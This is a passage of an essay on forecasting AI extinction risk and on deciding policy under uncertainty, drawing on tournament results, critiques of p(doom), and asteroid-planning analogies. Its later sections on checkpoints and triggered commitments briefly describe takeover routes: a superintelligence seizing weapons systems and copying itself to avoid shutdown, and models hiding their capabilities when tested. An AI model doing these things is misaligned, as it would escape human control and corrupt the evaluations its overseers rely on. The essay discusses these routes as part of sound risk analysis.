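The experts' extinction estimate is eight times the superforecasters', but their probability of AGI by 2100 is only slightly higher. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its probability of AGI gives a rough chance of extinction if AGI arrives: 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3.4% for the experts. If the superforecasters had been certain of AGI, their extinction estimate would have risen only from 0.38% to about 0.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's later project with 22 participants found the same pattern in a more extreme form.

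These numbers are less reliable than they look, because superforecasters gave inconsistent answers about the distant future. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years. People who are excellent at forecasting events a year ahead can evidently be careless about long-range questions, at least when they aren't paid for accuracy.

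### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Those 38 covered renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons as well as AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

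| What AI achieved by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (the broad multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

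Each of the four results alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same advances in language models produced all four, so the true figure is somewhere in between. This is good evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, and a reason to be wary of the superforecasters' 1% probability of AGI by 2030.

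The institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risk of extinction. This is consistent with the table, which compares two groups on four questions about AI, because the overall scores include many questions on which knowledge of AI was no help. With so few questions, the institute could also have missed a weak relationship. Good forecasters gave very different risk estimates, so identifying the best forecasters would not settle how high the risk is.

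### From three years to the end of the century

Even a strong relationship would have been hard to interpret. Superforecasters earned the name mostly on questions about politics and economics that had answers within a year or so, which let them see their mistakes and adjust. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their advantage extends to technical subjects, distant dates or events unlike any in the past, and a forecast of extinction from AI involves all three.

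The tournament also could not directly reward accuracy about 2100, so it used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters earn more by predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought if careful people arrive at similar answers, but it can equally reward someone for guessing a mistake that the others share.

The short-term questions also test only part of what the long-term estimate requires. A person may forecast benchmark scores accurately without knowing whether a system far more capable than people would seek power, or whether people could stop it. The experts' better forecasts of maths scores therefore give some support to their dates for AGI, but much less to their estimate of a roughly 3% chance of extinction if AGI arrives.

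Waiting for the outcome will do little to identify the better forecasters. Superforecasters put the probability that AI will not cause extinction by 2100 at 99.62%, and experts put it at 97%. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. Surviving a hundred separate dangers with the same forecasts would favour them by about 14 to 1.

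## Deciding what to do when forecasts are unreliable

Governments can't wait until 2100 to learn whether the superforecasters or the experts had the better estimate of extinction risk. They could disregard all such estimates, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay in 2024 and reissued it in AI as Normal Technology in October 2026 because they thought talk of "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will destroy humanity, was influencing policy more than ever.

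Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar cases. The second is to use a model. Astronomers can calculate how often large asteroids hit the Earth because the physics is well understood and thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable model for AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a fairly worried AI expert's estimate was at least 100 times that of a fairly unworried superforecaster.

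Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust. They calculate that Brier scores would need roughly a trillion forecasts to reliably distinguish two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, if one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. So many forecasts are needed because the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, about events with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, fewer than a thousand would probably be enough. People's skill at forecasting rare events can therefore be tested. It is still doubtful whether skill with earthquakes and coups would carry over to superintelligence, and this is the better part of their argument.

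Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that under the usual scoring rules, an unsure forecaster scores best by reporting the average of the figures she finds plausible, which may be far above the median. But the average is the right number for policy, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should act on a risk of about 1%.

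They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Their objection is partly political. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't count as an explanation.

### Who has to prove what

A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they know what would increase it. They explain that they examine only the reasons for thinking the estimates too high because the people who want restrictions rely on high estimates and so bear the burden of proof.

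The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from Heather Douglas, another philosopher. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A rule that companies must report dangerous test results resembles the emergency room, because it does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A ban on a whole technology is more like the courtroom, because it takes a great deal away from people who have done nothing wrong.

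Price also argues that a probability can be useful without statistics behind it. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that the engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and the crews died on two of them, so the engineers' rough judgement was close. But the engineers drew on their experience with the shuttle, and nobody has comparable experience with a superintelligence.

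Price says that doing nothing is just one of the options when a decision can't be avoided. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, through policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. An example with invented figures shows how much such policies can help. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Some cheap measures, such as better computer security, would cut the risk by a tenth and bring other benefits worth one unit more than the measures cost. Severe restrictions would halve the risk but cost 20 units.

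| Policy | Expected cost if the risk is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cheap measures | −0.9 | 8 | 89 |
| Severe restrictions | 20 | 25 | 70 |

The cheap measures are better than doing nothing in every column, so a government can adopt them without settling the argument about probabilities. Deciding whether to go further is harder because it depends on the risk. The reader who replied to the essay wanted policies that also help if the risk is high. The restrictions are clearly better at a risk of 10%, and the two policies are equally good at 5.25%. A government that adopts only the cheap measures is therefore acting as if the risk were below about 5%, even if no official gives a figure.

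Deciding whether to restrict AI development doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk, only a view about whether it is above or below 5%. But the decision also depends on whether restrictions would halve the risk, and p(doom) gives no information about that, as another reader of the essay pointed out. Restrictions could increase the danger if they drove development towards less careful companies. Two people who agree on a 10% risk can therefore disagree about a ban, and better forecasts of AI progress might not settle the disagreement.

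### When the argument itself may be wrong

Price suggests commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude guide to the risk people should accept. Probably no argument could show that the risk from AI is that low, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be higher than one in 10 million.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has calculated it on the assumption that her argument is sound. Let *f* be the chance that the argument is flawed, *r*₁ the risk if it is sound, and *r*₂ the risk if it is flawed. The full probability is

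$$P(\text{disaster}) = r_1(1 - f) + r_2 f.$$

Suppose a safety report puts a risk at one in a million. If the report has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total is

$$10^{-6} \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 10^{-4},$$

or about one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of their papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. In 1954 the designers of the *Castle Bravo* hydrogen bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese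 fisherman.

They apply the formula to particle colliders. One study used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one, far more than the risk it was meant to measure. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the anthropic shadow. If Thomas's reply to that idea is right, the original argument had no such gap and Tegmark and Bostrom were mistaken, but either way an expert made an error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. That collider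 may well be safe, but people aren't reliable enough to justify a number that small.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who claims that the risk from AI is negligible. Pinker calls the doom scenarios "preposterous", but he should think it much more likely that he has misjudged them than that word implies.

Very confident arguments for doom need the opposite correction. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99.99% chance that AI will kill everyone. She admits a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and thinks the danger would be 50% if it is. Then her chance of survival is

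$$0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.01 \approx 0.005,$$

or one in 200 instead of one in 10,000. If she admits a 20% chance of a flaw, it rises to one in ten. In Shah's example of a foundation choosing between AI and pandemics, that would make pandemic work a thousand times as valuable.

Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed hardly changes estimates in the middle. If Carlsmith's argument for a 5% risk had a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the corrected estimate would be 4.2%. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust claims of near-certainty on either side, but it helps very little in choosing between 2% and 20%.

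The hardest number to estimate is *r*₂, the risk if the argument is flawed. Critics told Ord and colleagues that their method would forbid everything, because nobody can strictly prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no known way for a pencil to do that, so dropping it is no more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one. AI is different because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe.

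Adding a second safety argument as good as the first reduces the chance that all the arguments are flawed from 1% to one in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a million. This works only if a flaw in one argument doesn't make a flaw in the other more likely. Two arguments that both assume AI will stay easy to switch off would both fail if that assumption were wrong.

### How long preparation takes

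*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) lists the frequent objection that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, so working on its dangers now is a waste. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such work to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start working on the problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. He also thought it misleading to compare worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI.

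The lead time can be put into numbers. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 40 years from now, and people need *L* years to prepare for it. If they start after *s* years, they are too late whenever AI arrives before *s* + *L*, which has a probability of

$$P(\text{too late}) = \frac{s + L - 5}{35}$$

as long as the result is between 0 and 1.

| Years of preparation needed | Too late if work starts now | Too late if it starts in ten years |
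|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 29% |
| 15 | 29% | 57% |
| 30 | 71% | 100% |

With 15 years of preparation, each year of delay adds about three percentage points. The 57% includes a 14% chance that AI arrives before the work has begun.

These results depend on a forecast, but it doesn't have to be precise. Someone who was sure that AI couldn't arrive for 30 years, and that 15 years of preparation would be enough, could safely wait 15 years before starting. She would have to be right about both numbers, and people who say there is plenty of time usually give only the first. In Russell's asteroid example, work starts at once because nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

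The comparison with an asteroid fails in several ways, though. Astronomers can watch an asteroid and quickly improve their estimates, but nobody can take a measurement that would do the same for AI. In early 2025 the astronomer Stephen Smartt explained that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 and that more measurements of its position would settle the matter. Within weeks, new measurements had lowered the estimate to nearly zero.

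Engineers planning to deflect an asteroid also know roughly what it is like, whereas people preparing for AI may spend years on a type of system that nobody ends up building. Anyone who prepared in 2008 for Omohundro's self-rewriting machines would have had this problem. It lowers the value of starting early, though less for work that would be useful for many types of system, such as training researchers and learning how to test AI.

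The largest difference between AI and an asteroid is that people make AI, so they could decide not to build it. But unlike an asteroid, AI would also bring benefits, which gives many people a reason to develop it faster. Research that makes AI easier to control may also speed up development by making AI more useful.

### Acting on a one per cent chance

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks the case for taking AI risk seriously needs much less than a forecast of 5 to 40 years. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he argues that superintelligence is possible in principle, that nothing guarantees society will prevent it, and that we should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. He adds that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that even gradual progress might slowly take power away from people. He concludes that if there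 is a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade, we should urgently investigate the danger and invest in precautions.

The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If "can't be confident" means a 10% chance of extinction once it arrives, the overall risk is 0.1%. With more than 8 billion people alive, that is still more than 8 million expected deaths.

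Governments already use a 1% threshold for a much smaller danger, asteroid impacts. According to Smartt, an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 would have destroyed an area about 50 kilometres across. SMPAG, a group of space agencies that plans asteroid missions, holds that planning should start when an object more than 50 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. At that threshold, the agencies accept planning for about 99 objects that miss for every one that hits. So Chappell is not asking for unusual caution, as long as the response is as modest as planning.

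One commenter denied that the probability was as high as 1%. In his view, superintelligence has only a tiny chance of arriving in any given decade, and today's language models are not evidence of a higher chance because they lack abilities it would need. He recalled that Ada Lovelace had warned in 1843 against exaggerating what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. Nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another century. Chappell answered that Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle and still have thought her time more promising than most. Chappell is right that "at least 1%" is a very weak claim. After several years in which most forecasters underestimated AI, it is hard to be confident that the probability is far below 1%.

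The commenter's stronger objection was that companies, universities and governments already work on AI safety, and that researchers can't study a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to judge. Chappell's argument is a good answer to people who think the subject isn't worth discussing, which is all he meant it to be. It can't show how much more anyone should spend or what they should spend it on.

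### Waiting for a checkpoint

Many people who accept that superintelligence could be dangerous still think we can wait, because we will have many chances to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. Its shortest version is Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer: "don't build one." A longer one, from Blake Richards and his co-authors, points out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until someone had automated the whole economy. It would also need access to weapons. Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice AI trying to kill them and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

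As Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument, AI could threaten humanity only after people had built a superintelligence, given up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy, let it have weapons and lost the ability to shut it down. People could intervene at each point, so they are able to prevent the disaster.

The paper finds most of these checkpoints unpromising because they come after superintelligence exists. By definition, a superintelligence would be much better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money in financial markets, break into weapons systems instead of waiting for permission to use them, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. This is a good reply if a machine fits the definition. But AI will probably spend some time being dangerous in some ways and inept in others, and during that time a refusal to connect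 it to weapons could matter a great deal. Estimating how long that period will last requires a capability forecast.

The remaining checkpoint is the decision to build superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues see two problems with relying on it. Developers may not recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, since new abilities can appear without warning and nobody fully understands how the models work. Competing companies must also agree to stop. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, no leading company joined. That is discouraging, but most executives considered the danger distant, so their refusal is weak evidence of what they would do after a serious accident.

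One way to deal with both problems is to agree on the response in advance. Space agencies settled their asteroid criteria at a meeting in Vienna in February 2017, when no particular asteroid was at issue. SMPAG records that they also agreed to issue warnings for any object over 10 metres across with more than a 1% chance of impact. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, the United Nations formally notified its member states for the first time when asteroid 2024 YR4 met the criteria. The agencies did not have to debate whether a 1% chance warranted a warning, because they had settled that eight years earlier.

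AI companies and governments can make similar commitments, triggered by what AI can do instead of by the probability that it will kill everyone. A company might promise, for example, that if tests show that a model can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown, it won't release the model until specified safeguards are in place. No one has to predict when this will happen. A sceptic who thinks it never will can sign and expect to give up little. This test would also suit the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who said that a demonstration of these abilities would change their minds.

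The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. If an ability doubles every *d* months, the warning lasts

$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{dangerous level}}{\text{trigger level}}\right)$$

months. Suppose the ability doubles every four months, like the METR time horizons, and the trigger is one-eighth of the dangerous level. That leaves three doublings, or a year. If AI then speeds up its own development so that the ability doubles every two months, the warning shrinks to six months. A warning of 15 years would require 45 doublings, and so a trigger at about one 35-trillionth of the dangerous level, which is absurd. Triggered commitments therefore suit responses that take weeks or months, such as securing a model or stopping its release. If some necessary research takes 15 years, it has to start long before any trigger.

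They can fail in other ways too. Nobody knows exactly what level of capability is dangerous, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. A company would also have to keep its promise just when its new model was most valuable.

### The cost of a false alarm

If people respond to the warnings with a pause that delays AI by a year, and the danger turns out never to have existed, a million people die whom AI would have saved, assuming it would have saved a million lives in that year. Counting only people now alive, a pause would be worth that loss if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than one in 8,000. This arithmetic is behind Price's low bar. The required reduction looks easy to achieve, though a pause that did nothing to reduce the risk would fail the test however high p(doom) was.

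Concern about extinction could also draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed other risks. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that one concern had crowded out the other and found very little. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on faked images and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics had also held steady or grown. One of the paper's main authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, but readers can check the examples. Extinction got much less attention then than it does in late 2026, so the finding may no longer hold.

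Warnings can also make the danger worse. Marcus says talk of imminent AGI has made governments so eager for AI that they have begun to use unreliable systems in war. Governments might have wanted military AI anyway, so it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed. He also fears that when real AGI arrives, people will have heard the warning too often to listen.

Helen Toner and the AI researcher David Krueger, who both spoke to Lovely for his MIT Technology Review article, similarly feared that forecasts of very early AGI would damage the credibility of people concerned about safety if the dates passed without it. This is a problem for anybody who follows Price's rule. If people warn of every disaster that has a 1% chance of happening, they will need to give 69 warnings before there is an even chance that at least one of the disasters happens, and by then few people will be listening.

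How much credibility people lose after a false alarm depends on what they said. Astronomers lost little over the asteroid 2024 YR4 because they had announced about a 2% chance of impact, explained that the figure would change as they took more measurements, and asked people only to keep watching. Similarly, someone who says that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, and that the world isn't ready for it, can honestly stand by both claims if it hasn't arrived by then, unlike someone who says that it will arrive. Forecasts that state the uncertainty get less attention, so people who believe the danger is urgent will be tempted to leave it out.
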